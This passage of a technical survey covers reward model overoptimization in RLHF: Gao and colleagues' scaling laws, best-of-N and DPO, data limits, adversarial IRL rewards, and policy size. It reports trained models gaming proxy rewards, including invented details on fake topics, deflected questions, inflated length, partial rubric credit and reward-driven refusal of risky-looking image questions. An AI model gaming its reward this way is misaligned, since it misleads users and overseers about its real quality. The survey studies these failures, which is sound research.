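For best-of-N, the KL divergence follows from N alone. Rank all the reference policy's completions to a prompt by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An ordinary sample is equally likely to have any rank $u$, while the best of N samples has rank $u$ with density $N u^{N-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected samples gives

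$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

or about 5.9 nats at N = 1,000 and 10.0 nats at N = 60,000. The formula assumes that no completions tie. If the reference policy always gave the same answer, for example, the true divergence would be 0 at every N.

### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{bo}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

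The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the curve bends down. This fitted $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient, which this section writes as $\beta_{\text{KL}}$.

For best-of-N, the derivative of the gold reward is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where it equals $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. For RL, the derivative is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold reward is $\beta d$.

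Suppose that $\alpha$ is 1 for both methods, and that $\beta$ is 0.2 for best-of-N and 0.4 for RL. These are invented values.

| Optimization | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| Best of 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| Best of 1,400 (peak) | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Best of 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| RL, early | 5.0 | 2.24 | 1.52 |
| RL, peak | 20.1 | 4.48 | 1.79 |
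| RL, late | 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |

Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 1,400 raises the true reward very little, and increasing it further to 60,000 lowers the reward slightly. Best-of-N would lose the whole gain only at $d = 5$, which takes about 200 billion samples per prompt. RL can go much further past its peak because each training step starts from the policy that the last step produced. In this example, RL loses the whole gain at a KL divergence of 148 nats.

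Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, before running the experiment up to N = 60,000, where the formula predicted the gold scores accurately. The evidence for the RL formula is weaker. They chose it after trying several forms, and checked it by fitting it to the low-divergence part of each curve and extrapolating. Its slope is also infinite at $d = 0$, so they think it probably fails near that point.

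They found no good formula for the proxy score. It eventually grows roughly in proportion to $d$ and gives no sign of where the gold reward peaks, so a developer who watches only the proxy can't tell when to stop optimizing.

### Why the gold reward levels off or falls

Gao and colleagues relate the two coefficients to different versions of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good once people make it a target.

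In the first version, the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise. If both parts are normally distributed with a mean of 0, the expected gold reward of an output with proxy score $\hat x$ is

$$\hat{x}\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the noise has half the variance of the gold reward, two-thirds of every proxy gain is a gain in gold reward. The gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues see this effect in how far $\alpha$ falls short of the proxy's own slope.

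A fall requires another cause, such as a relationship that holds in the data but not outside it. They give answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the comparisons, the proxy may learn to reward length itself, and optimization then produces answers so long that extra length no longer helps. They think failures of this kind are mostly responsible for $\beta$. This matches the mechanism in the previous section, where optimization shifts the policy towards rare outputs whose learned reward is wrong.

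How the gold reward changes with optimization depends on the reward model's errors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites theoretical work on best-of-N and similar methods in which the gold reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

Recent experiments have found that the gold reward can either level off or fall during training. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies from three model families on fixed proxies and evaluated them with two gold models. The gold reward levelled off, and 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead used a reward that scores answers against a written list of criteria. On one set of medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while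 the proxy kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

### Larger reward models and more data

With the policy and the amount of data fixed, Gao and colleagues found that both coefficients for best-of-N changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. For RL, the same $\alpha$ worked for every size, and only $\beta$ changed. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold reward peaked later and higher.

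Small reductions in $\beta$ matter a lot because it appears in an exponent in the RL formula. If $\beta$ falls from 0.4 to 0.35 in the example above, the peak moves from 20 to 41 nats and the highest gold reward rises from 1.79 to 2.24.

More data also raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients showed no clear trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A single pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes over the same comparisons lowered it only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different ones gave 0.655. The gold scores after optimization showed the same pattern, so the number of distinct comparisons mattered, not the number of training steps.

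Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same test loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this. This evidence doesn't contradict the theorems of Fluri and colleagues, which concern the worst reward model with a given error. The proxy reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments share an architecture, a source of data and a gold model, so they probably make similar mistakes.

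However, equally accurate reward models can lead to very different behaviour. Wang and colleagues compared two proxies with the same accuracy, neither of which could check facts. One gave high scores to confident, specific answers, and policies trained on it invented details about nonexistent things in 97% to 100% of test questions. The other rewarded answers that appeared diligent, and policies trained on it deflected 67% to 98% of factual questions.

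### What the KL divergence measures

RL uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization between methods, although it works well within one. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without raising the proxy or gold reward. The two methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. RL starts with a larger gap between the two rewards but reaches a higher peak gold reward.

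Later work agrees that RL is inefficient in this sense. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) cites evidence that best-of-N achieves a better trade-off than RL with a KL penalty between divergence and how often people or judges prefer the output. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the largest possible reward gain for a given KL divergence. In tests on safety and summarization, best-of-N came close to this limit, while two widely used RL algorithms, PPO and GRPO, stayed well below it.

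Gao and colleagues also tested whether a KL penalty improves RL. With a penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy score at any given divergence, but not a higher gold score. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would. This fits the example in the previous section, where a stronger penalty helped by keeping the policy closer to the reference.

They used no penalty in their other RL experiments because it only widened the gap between proxy and gold rewards. They caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version, so their runs without a penalty were still partly protected against rapid change.

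### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model altogether. *Direct alignment algorithms* adjust the language model directly on the comparisons, and the best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). They start from the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective, in which the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta_{\text{KL}}}$. Solving this for the reward gives

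$$r(x,y) = \beta_{\text{KL}} \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt and cancels when one compares two completions. Any policy therefore defines an implicit reward. DPO substitutes it into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy to predict people's choices.

Direct alignment algorithms train a policy on a fixed set of comparisons, so there is no frozen reward for it to exploit. Even so, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall. They trained models on the Reddit summaries with DPO, IPO and SLiC, which differ in their loss functions, and tried seven values of $\beta_{\text{KL}}$. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat the human-written ones.

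As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. When $\beta_{\text{KL}}$ let the policy move far from the reference, the policy performed best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. IPO was less prone to this decline than the other two methods. Correcting for summary length changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

Gao and colleagues' RL formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-N formula, fitted about equally well. The win rates clearly peak, but the fits are too close to choose between these two formulas.

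Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely under the reference policy. The data contain two comparisons of the first response with the second, and people preferred each response once. DPO's loss is lowest when those two responses are equally likely, and it doesn't depend on the third. A policy that gives the first two 50% each minimizes the loss, but so does one that gives them 1% each and the third 98%, although nobody has judged the third.

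This is the same problem as with response D in the GAIL example, except that the error now enters the policy directly. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three algorithms moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data. As with ordinary reward models, accuracy was a poor guide to performance. Among language models of the same size, how well the implicit reward predicted the human choices had no visible relation to the win rate.

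### How much optimization a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues could describe how the peak depends on the size of the reward model but had no formula for how it depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supply one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. In their formula, the gold reward a policy can gain grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons the policy's reward comes from and $K$ is the *divergence budget*, the maximum KL divergence allowed from the reference policy, in nats.

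They treat optimization as a problem of selection, in a set-up close to that of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). There is a large pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes some of the responses admissible, each with probability $p$. The reference policy picks among these without any information about their rewards, so it averages $\mu$. Someone then compares $M$ pairs of responses, chosen without advance knowledge of the rewards or the prompt. The optimized policy can use all the results. Its average gain over the reference policy, $\Delta$, satisfies

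$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof has two halves, one for each limit.

The first half concerns the divergence budget. A small KL divergence limits how much more often the policy can produce outputs that are rare under the reference policy. High rewards are rare under a normal distribution, so the gain is limited too. A standard inequality turns this into

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2} \quad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

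The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Best-of-N comes close to this bound. The best of 1,000 normal draws averages about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the bound at the corresponding $K$ of 5.9 nats is 3.44 standard deviations.

$M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are admissible for a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about other responses, so choosing one of them yields $\mu$ on average. At best, the policy finds the highest of about $2pM$ normal draws, which is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$ above $\mu$ on average. The argument holds regardless of how one fits the reward or how noisy the labels are.

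If $M$ = 300,000 and $p$ = 1, so that every comparison is relevant to every prompt, the data term is log(600,001), or about 13.3 nats, and the gain can't exceed 5.16$\sigma$. A larger divergence budget doesn't raise this limit. Doubling the data adds log 2, about 0.7 nats, to the data term and raises the limit to 5.29$\sigma$. Doubling the limit would take about 6 × 10²² comparisons. If only one response in a thousand is admissible for a given prompt, the data term is 6.4 nats.

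Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get reasonably close to the bound. They pick $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair, which ranks all of them. The data term in the resulting guarantee is $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$, or 6.7 nats in the example with $p$ = 1. That is half the upper bound's 13.3 nats, so the theory determines the useful budget only to within a factor of about two, and this factor grows as $p$ shrinks.

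The square root of $K$ comes from the normal distribution. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows more generally that the gain depends on the tail of the reward distribution under the reference policy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* replaces the square root with a term based on the Jeffreys divergence, which adds the KL divergences in both directions. For the optimal policy $\pi^*$ under a KL penalty, a short calculation gives the exact gain in the reward it trains on:

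$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \beta_{\text{KL}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^*)\big].$$

With normally distributed rewards, this becomes $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ again.

The law in $M$ and $K$ limits the gain but doesn't predict that the gold reward will fall. In the selection model, a well-built reward assigns the average score $\mu$ to every response that nobody compared, so extra optimization neither helps nor hurts. But a real reward model extrapolates to those responses, and its errors there can make the gold reward fall.

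### Testing the law in *M* and *K*

Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the law about data in an updated version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. The gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a reward model with 70 billion parameters. A fixed language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model compared them in 300 pairs per prompt, for 300,000 comparisons in total. They fitted proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, adding data one prompt at a time.

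They then optimized against each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt, using best-of-N and exponential tilting of the sampled responses. For each dataset size, they recorded the highest gold reward at any optimization strength and fitted these maxima with $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$.

The fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak ($R^2$) for all three proxy sizes and both methods. For the smallest proxy with best-of-N, $R^2$ was 0.992, compared with 0.803 for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 0.571 for a straight line in $M$. With realistic noise, which reversed about a third of the labels, $R^2$ was still around 0.95 to 0.96.

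The results are strong evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root. For the smallest proxy, a fit in $\log M$ gave 0.990, too close to 0.992 to distinguish the two, and it did slightly better than the square root once the labels were noisy. The square root fit clearly better only for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. Each fit also has only ten points and two free coefficients.

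The experiment doesn't test the figure of 13.3 nats either, because best of 8,192 reaches only 8.0 nats. The gold rewards weren't quite normally distributed for the four prompts that the researchers examined, so the law seems to hold even when its assumptions aren't met exactly. The researchers did not train any policies with RL, which they leave for future work.

All of these scaling laws use a gold model in place of human judges, and for the direct alignment algorithms that model is GPT-4. Gao and colleagues note that this omits a second source of overoptimization, the gap between the labels people give and what they want. One of their examples shows how much a gold model can differ from a sensible human judge. They asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Best of 10 chose "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. Best of 100 chose an answer about a tornado, with a higher proxy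 score but a gold score of −0.34. Best of 30,000 chose an answer about potholes, which got a gold score of 0.55, above the correct answer. The early summarization experiment is therefore important, because people judged its outputs and the same rise and fall appeared.

The data behind a frozen reward model support only a limited amount of optimization. Aouad and colleagues advise setting the divergence budget in proportion to $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization. By this rule, each extra nat of divergence takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons, so collecting enough of the same kind of data to train much further soon becomes too expensive.

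The rule is hard to apply directly because nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, and Aouad and colleagues located each peak by looking at the gold scores. An RL run may also use tens of nats on changes that don't affect the reward, so a budget measured with best-of-N doesn't carry over to RL. The law also assumes that people choose which pairs to compare without knowing anything about the rewards. Refitting violates that assumption because the new comparisons come from a policy that has already moved towards high scores.

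## How far the two failures are the same

In both the Atari experiments and Gao and colleagues' language model experiments, the gold reward fell while the proxy reward rose. But the experiments differ in almost every part of their design. The table compares relearning experiments on games and simulated robots with a standard RLHF run.

| | Relearning failure | Overoptimization in standard RLHF |
|---|---|---|
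| Source of the reward's data | Mostly the in-loop policy, plus an expert in IRL | The reference policy, or models close to it |
| Co-adapted reward | Yes, with 50 rounds of refitting in HalfCheetah and 500 in Atari | No |
| Start of the new policy | Usually random weights | A pretrained model that already follows instructions |
| Restraint on the new policy | Usually none | Usually a KL penalty, sometimes only early stopping |
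| Sign of failure | Gold return far below the in-loop policy's | Gold reward below its own earlier peak |

The KL penalty matters less than it seems from the table. Gao and colleagues ran most of their RL experiments without one. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used a coefficient of 0.0001, at which the penalty for moving 200 nats is only 0.02 units of reward. Some of the paper's policies moved further.

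The starting point probably does more to keep a language model near the data. The model begins by writing the kind of text that people compared, so the reward is most accurate in the first steps of training, and its errors matter more as the policy moves away from that text. A robot policy with random weights begins by flailing, which the comparisons may barely cover, so its reward can be wrong or uninformative from the first step.

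The two failures are also measured against different baselines. A policy is overoptimized if it does worse than it did earlier in training, even if it is still better than the model it started from. Relearning fails if a freshly trained policy scores lower than the policy it is compared with, whether the fresh policy improved and then collapsed or never learned anything.

### An ordinary RLHF run is already a from-scratch test

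In standard RLHF, developers freeze the reward model before RL begins, so the policy that comes out of RL had no part in shaping the reward. Although this policy starts from a pretrained model, it is new to the reward, so every ordinary run repeats the test that Ibarz and colleagues had to set up as a separate experiment. A bad reward can't be hidden by the good behaviour of a policy trained alongside it. The policy and reward can co-adapt only if developers refit the reward during training.

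Co-adaptation can't explain Gao and colleagues' curves, because their policies exploited rewards that were never co-adapted. This makes the control results harder to interpret, since a fresh policy's exploitation of a co-adapted reward doesn't show that co-adaptation caused the exploitation. To show that, researchers would have to train fresh policies on both the co-adapted reward and a second reward, fitted to the same number of comparisons from policies that had never trained on it. Ibarz and colleagues had no such second reward. The HalfCheetah experiment comes closer, because McKinney and colleagues varied the amount of in-loop training and held the number of comparisons fixed, but all of their rewards were co-adapted to some degree.

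Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, report another failure without co-adaptation. They trained a language-model policy to write research abstracts, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as a frozen judge. The judge compared a generated abstract with a real one, and the policy earned a reward of 1 if the judge mistook the generated one for the real one. All the real abstracts were biomedical, which the researchers told the judge but not the policy. The reward rose steadily, but the policy did not learn to write biomedical abstracts. By the end, 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about the toxic effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters.

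With a judge trained alongside the policy, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical and their diversity recovered to about its starting level. The difference can't all be credited to refitting, because the co-trained judge was also a different model, Qwen3-14B, and scored one abstract at a time instead of comparing two.

A frozen reward can also stay accurate during training. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports training language models on mathematics with a frozen critic as the reward. The critic is a network that predicts how well an answer will turn out, and its accuracy is measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one. Over 310 training steps, the AUC on the policies' own answers showed no significant trend in any run that stayed healthy. But when the reward was the critic's continuous score, the policies exploited a length-related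 bias in it. Accuracy on the AIME 2026 competition problems reached 29.2%, above the 25.0% of a fully supervised run, and later declined as answer length drifted.

The closest language-model counterpart to relearning comes from Wolf and colleagues, who did refit the reward. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new, much smaller reward model. In their most robust version, they then restarted the policy from the same supervised model, so each round trained a fresh policy on a reward based on the outputs of earlier policies, which had trained on earlier versions of that reward.

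Later rounds went better than earlier ones, but they should have gone worse if this process made rewards unfit for a new policy. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round. Policies in the first round fell to negative gold scores beyond about 200 nats, while those in the fourth stayed positive.

In that version, Wolf and colleagues kept every earlier comparison, including those between outputs of the supervised model, from which each new policy starts. Fitting each reward only to the newest comparisons still did much better than the first round, though not as well as keeping them all. The advantage of keeping them all seems to come mostly from having more data. When they sampled comparisons from all the rounds but held the total constant, the results were only slightly better than with the newest comparisons alone.

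So dropping the early data did little harm here, whereas McKinney and colleagues suspect that too little early behaviour ruined their HalfCheetah rewards. One plausible reason is that an optimized language model still writes much like the supervised model, while a robot that has learned to run moves very differently from an untrained one. Co-adaptation was also milder here, with four rounds and a 410-million-parameter policy, than in Atari, with 500 rounds.

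### Three causes of failure

Poor coverage in the training data is the cause the two failures share. It explains both the unvisited grid cells that score high by accident and the rare completions that a reward model overrates. In principle, more varied data would fix it.

Adversarial methods have a problem that would remain even with unlimited data on every state and action. Their reward compares the expert with the current policy, so at GAIL's equilibrium it is the same for everything the two do equally often. A reward fitted to preference comparisons doesn't depend on the current policy in this way.

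Real discriminators may retain more information than the algebra implies. Bou and colleagues also trained a small language model to multiply four-digit numbers. Its only reward was a co-trained judge's estimate of whether an answer came from the set of correct products. As the model improved, the judge's accuracy fell towards chance, as the theory predicts, but its scores remained correlated with how close an answer was to the true product. The judge is also a language model, and it may keep what it has learned about arithmetic even when most of the answers it sees are correct. Bou and colleagues did not train a new model on the final judge, so it is unclear whether the judge retained enough information to be reusable.

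The remaining cause is a reward that ranks good behaviour above bad but gives a beginner nothing to learn from, because everything the beginner does earns about the same score. This involves no exploitation, and even a perfectly accurate reward can have this defect. In another of Bou and colleagues' tasks, a model had to derive a molecule's chemical formula from a text description of its structure, and the exact reward was 1 for a correct formula and 0 otherwise. Their RL algorithm, GRPO, generates eight answers per prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight are wrong, none scores above average, so the reward gives no learning signal for that prompt. For a problem that the model solves 2% of the time, this happens in 0.98⁸, or 85%, of groups.

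Training on the exact reward reached 67.9% accuracy. Training on the largest judge, which gives different wrong answers different scores, reached 81.6% and improved faster. Bou and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that the exact reward doesn't distinguish between wrong answers. Training the model to reproduce the correct formulas gave 94.5%, so the task was well within its reach.

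An in-loop policy is partly protected from this problem because each refit of the reward uses comparisons of the policy's current behavior, which help the reward distinguish slightly better attempts from slightly worse ones. A fresh policy gets only the final reward. If that reward no longer distinguishes usefully among clumsy movements, the fresh policy can get stuck at a stage that the in-loop policy passed through easily. Language models run into this less often because pretraining makes them competent from the start, but the chemistry task shows that this isn't always enough.

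### Telling exploitation from failure to learn

When a fresh policy's gold return is low, a high proxy return points to exploitation and a low one to failure to learn. A learned reward has an arbitrary zero point and scale, so researchers need reference scores to judge whether a proxy return is high. They can get two by scoring an untrained policy and the in-loop policy on the same frozen reward that the fresh policy trained on. The table gives invented proxy returns for three fresh policies, all with low gold returns.

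| Untrained policy | In-loop policy | Fresh policy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 140 | The fresh policy exploited the reward |
| 0 | 100 | 10 | The fresh policy failed to learn |
| 98 | 100 | 99 | The reward barely separates good behaviour from bad |

In the second row, the in-loop policy's score shows that the reward scores good behaviour highly and that the fresh policy didn't find it. The optimizer may be the cause, and training another policy on the gold reward with the same settings would help to check. If that policy succeeds, the learned reward probably guides a policy poorly when training starts from scratch. The third row is the expected result of an adversarial reward at equilibrium. Such a reward can also produce the first row if it happens to give some unvisited behaviour a high score.

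The test assumes that the gold reward is what the labellers wanted. Ibarz and colleagues list two reasons why an agent might do badly when a program generates the labels from the game score: the reward model fits the labels poorly, or the agent fails to maximize the learned reward. When people provide the labels, they may also make mistakes or have aims that differ from the game's scoring. The contractors who penalized deaths in Montezuma's Revenge had a different aim of this kind. An agent that avoided dying could have had a high proxy return and a low score while doing what they wanted.

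The control results from earlier sections sort out as follows.

- In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the learned return climbed as the game score collapsed, so the new Atari agents exploited the reward.
- The low-scoring fresh policies in the "stay inside" grid were near-optimal for their frozen rewards, so they were exploiting them.
- The new tomato-watering policy that stayed in one cell was exploiting a reward that paid for repeated visits.
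- The test can't settle McKinney and colleagues' HalfCheetah result without the learned returns, though their own explanation, poor guidance for random policies, would be a failure to learn.
- None of the maximum-entropy rewards that Ovinnikov and colleagues learned for the ant robot got a new policy to move, which looks like failure to learn, although a reward that favoured standing still would give the same true return.
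- The AIRL reward that Ni and colleagues tested on HalfCheetah was not a clear relearning failure, because the in-loop policy had already done badly with it.

McKinney and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiment is the best evidence that more in-loop training can make a reward worse for a new policy. The result may have nothing to do with exploitation, so it is risky to treat it as a robotic version of Gao and colleagues' curves.

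### An adversarial reward for a language model

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) combines both subjects in one system. Its method, PARED, learns an adversarial IRL reward for a language model and can freeze that reward or keep refitting it. In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adult users and half for children. The policy was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters.

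PARED reduces each response to eight numbers. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, five are topic proportions, and the last is the length in tokens divided by 2,048. A logistic classifier takes these features, their squares and their pairwise products, and estimates the probability $D$ that the response is a demonstration rather than one of the policy's own. The reward is $\log D$. Each audience has its own classifier with 44 weights, few enough for a person to inspect.

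In the frozen runs, the researchers fitted this discriminator once, to the demonstrations and the initial policy's responses, and then trained the policy for 1,250 steps with a KL penalty. In the refitted runs, they also updated the discriminator throughout training. Each update gave half its weight to the original data and half to responses from the latest 30 steps, paired with matching demonstrations. Some policies started from the original model and others from a version fine-tuned first on the demonstrations.

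Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the trained policies' answers with the original model's on 400 prompts for each audience. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won, excluding ties.

| Features | Starting model | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | Original | 67.0 | 72.1 |
| All eight | Supervised | 58.1 | 85.8 |
| Seven, without length | Original | 83.2 | 84.6 |
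| Seven, without length | Supervised | 83.7 | 84.6 |

The supervised model won 79.0% before any RL, so training on the frozen eight-feature reward made it considerably worse, while training on the refitted reward improved it. When the judge compared the two trained policies directly, it preferred the one trained on the refitted reward 84.2% of the time.

The gap came from one exploitable feature, response length. With the frozen reward and a supervised start, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. With refitting, it ended near 648. Without length among the features, freezing and refitting gave almost the same win rate. A frozen adversarial reward can therefore train a policy well for this many steps if the policy can't easily exploit its features.

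The shortcut worked through the discriminators' weights on length. In the adult discriminator, normalized length had a weight of 2.57 and its square 2.75. Lengthening a response from 574 to 1,480 tokens adds about 2.4 to the log-odds through these two terms, which multiplies the estimated odds that the response is a demonstration by about 11. For the child discriminator, the factor is about 8. Interactions between length and the other features change the exact figures, but the policy did learn to write longer responses.

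PARED also has a measure of proxy reward, the AUC, which is the chance that the discriminator scores a random demonstration above a random response from the policy. An AUC of 0.5 means that the discriminator favors neither. Under the frozen reward, the AUC fell to 0.076. The policy's responses outscored the demonstrations about 92% of the time even as the judge rated the responses worse, which is the pattern of exploitation. With refitting, the AUC stayed near 0.54.

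Both poor coverage and the dependence on an opponent could have contributed. The discriminator was fitted mostly to responses of ordinary length, and its formula extrapolated to very long ones. The supervised model's responses were also so close to the demonstrations that a newly fitted discriminator could hardly tell them apart (AUC 0.52). Its weights therefore described small remaining differences, which the frozen reward kept rewarding for the whole run. The original model's responses were much easier to distinguish from the demonstrations (AUC 0.83), and when training started from that model, the frozen reward caused no comparable growth in length. This fits the idea that an adversarial reward becomes less useful as its opponent approaches the expert, but one pair of starting points can't establish it.

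The evidence on quality comes from a single judge model. Wiliński and colleagues showed it each pair in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties, but they warn that it may favour a certain style or length. A preference for short answers could explain part of the frozen policy's low win rate, though a preference for long ones would have helped that policy. The confidence intervals also leave out variation between training runs. The changes in length and AUC don't depend on the judge.

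PARED's frozen reward was fitted to the initial policy, so the experiment doesn't test a reward frozen *after* co-adaptation. In that respect the frozen run resembles standard RLHF more than the Atari test. Testing a co-adapted reward would require freezing the discriminator from the end of a refitted run and training a new copy of the supervised model on it. Refitting kept the policy's average length near 648 tokens, so the final discriminator had probably seen few responses of 1,480 tokens, and it's unclear whether it would stop a new policy from writing them.

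## Whether a stronger policy exploits a reward more

Developers usually reuse a reward because they want a better policy than the one they have. If stronger policies exploit the same reward more, reuse is riskiest when it would be most valuable. A policy can be stronger because its model is larger, it trains for more steps, or it uses a better search procedure to find high scores, and the evidence differs for each.

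### Larger models

Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward models. They had expected the larger policy to overoptimize sooner, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both sizes, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same too. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization.

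One suggested explanation is that RL in this setting only adjusts the initial policy's distribution according to the reward. The tilting formula from earlier sections implies the same. Model size enters it only through $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so two models that start with similar outputs will shift towards the same errors. But comparing only two sizes, a factor of five apart, could easily miss a trend.

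Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that larger policies sometimes did worse on the true reward. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards by hand for four simulated tasks and varied the number of parameters in the policy by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. With five of the nine proxies, the true reward dropped as the policy grew, and with four of those five it dropped abruptly at a certain model size.

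One such threshold appeared in a traffic simulation that used average speed as the proxy, as the PBRR experiments did. Smaller policies let the self-driving cars merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic a little, while larger ones blocked the ramp. In the pandemic simulation, where the proxy again left out political cost, larger policies imposed restrictions before many signs of infection appeared. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low.

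Larger policies did no such harm with the other four proxies. One of those proxies rewarded a plane in an Atari game for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger policies generally flew better and survived longer, so they also scored more points.

The two studies need not conflict. Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence, while Pan and colleagues compared them after training, when a larger policy may have moved further from its starting point. Both of Gao and colleagues' policies were also pretrained language models that could probably already write the kinds of answer their reward models overrated, whereas in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, only the larger policies learned to block the ramp. Some of Pan and colleagues' handwritten proxies also left out a whole part of the goal, so the behaviour that maximized them was bound to be bad.

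On this reading, size makes exploitation worse when the exploit takes skill that smaller policies lack. Neither study tested this directly.

### Several policy sizes on one fixed reward

Few recent experiments seem to train policies of several sizes on one frozen reward, and few of those use a reward fitted to comparisons. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward by checking each answer against a written list of criteria. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of newly credited criteria that three stronger models unanimously rejected.

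That share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for all three sizes. The stronger models still rated the larger policies' answers as better. The exploits took little skill. For example, across the main experiments, the verifier gave about a third of its wrong credits to answers that met only one of a criterion's two requirements.

Larger policies exploited the reward less often in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The task was to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, but the handwritten reward scored only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusal. A much larger model classified which responses exploited the reward. The rate of exploitation was 42.6% for a policy with 2 billion parameters, 33.2% for 4 billion, 19.1% for 8 billion and 18.3% for 32 billion.

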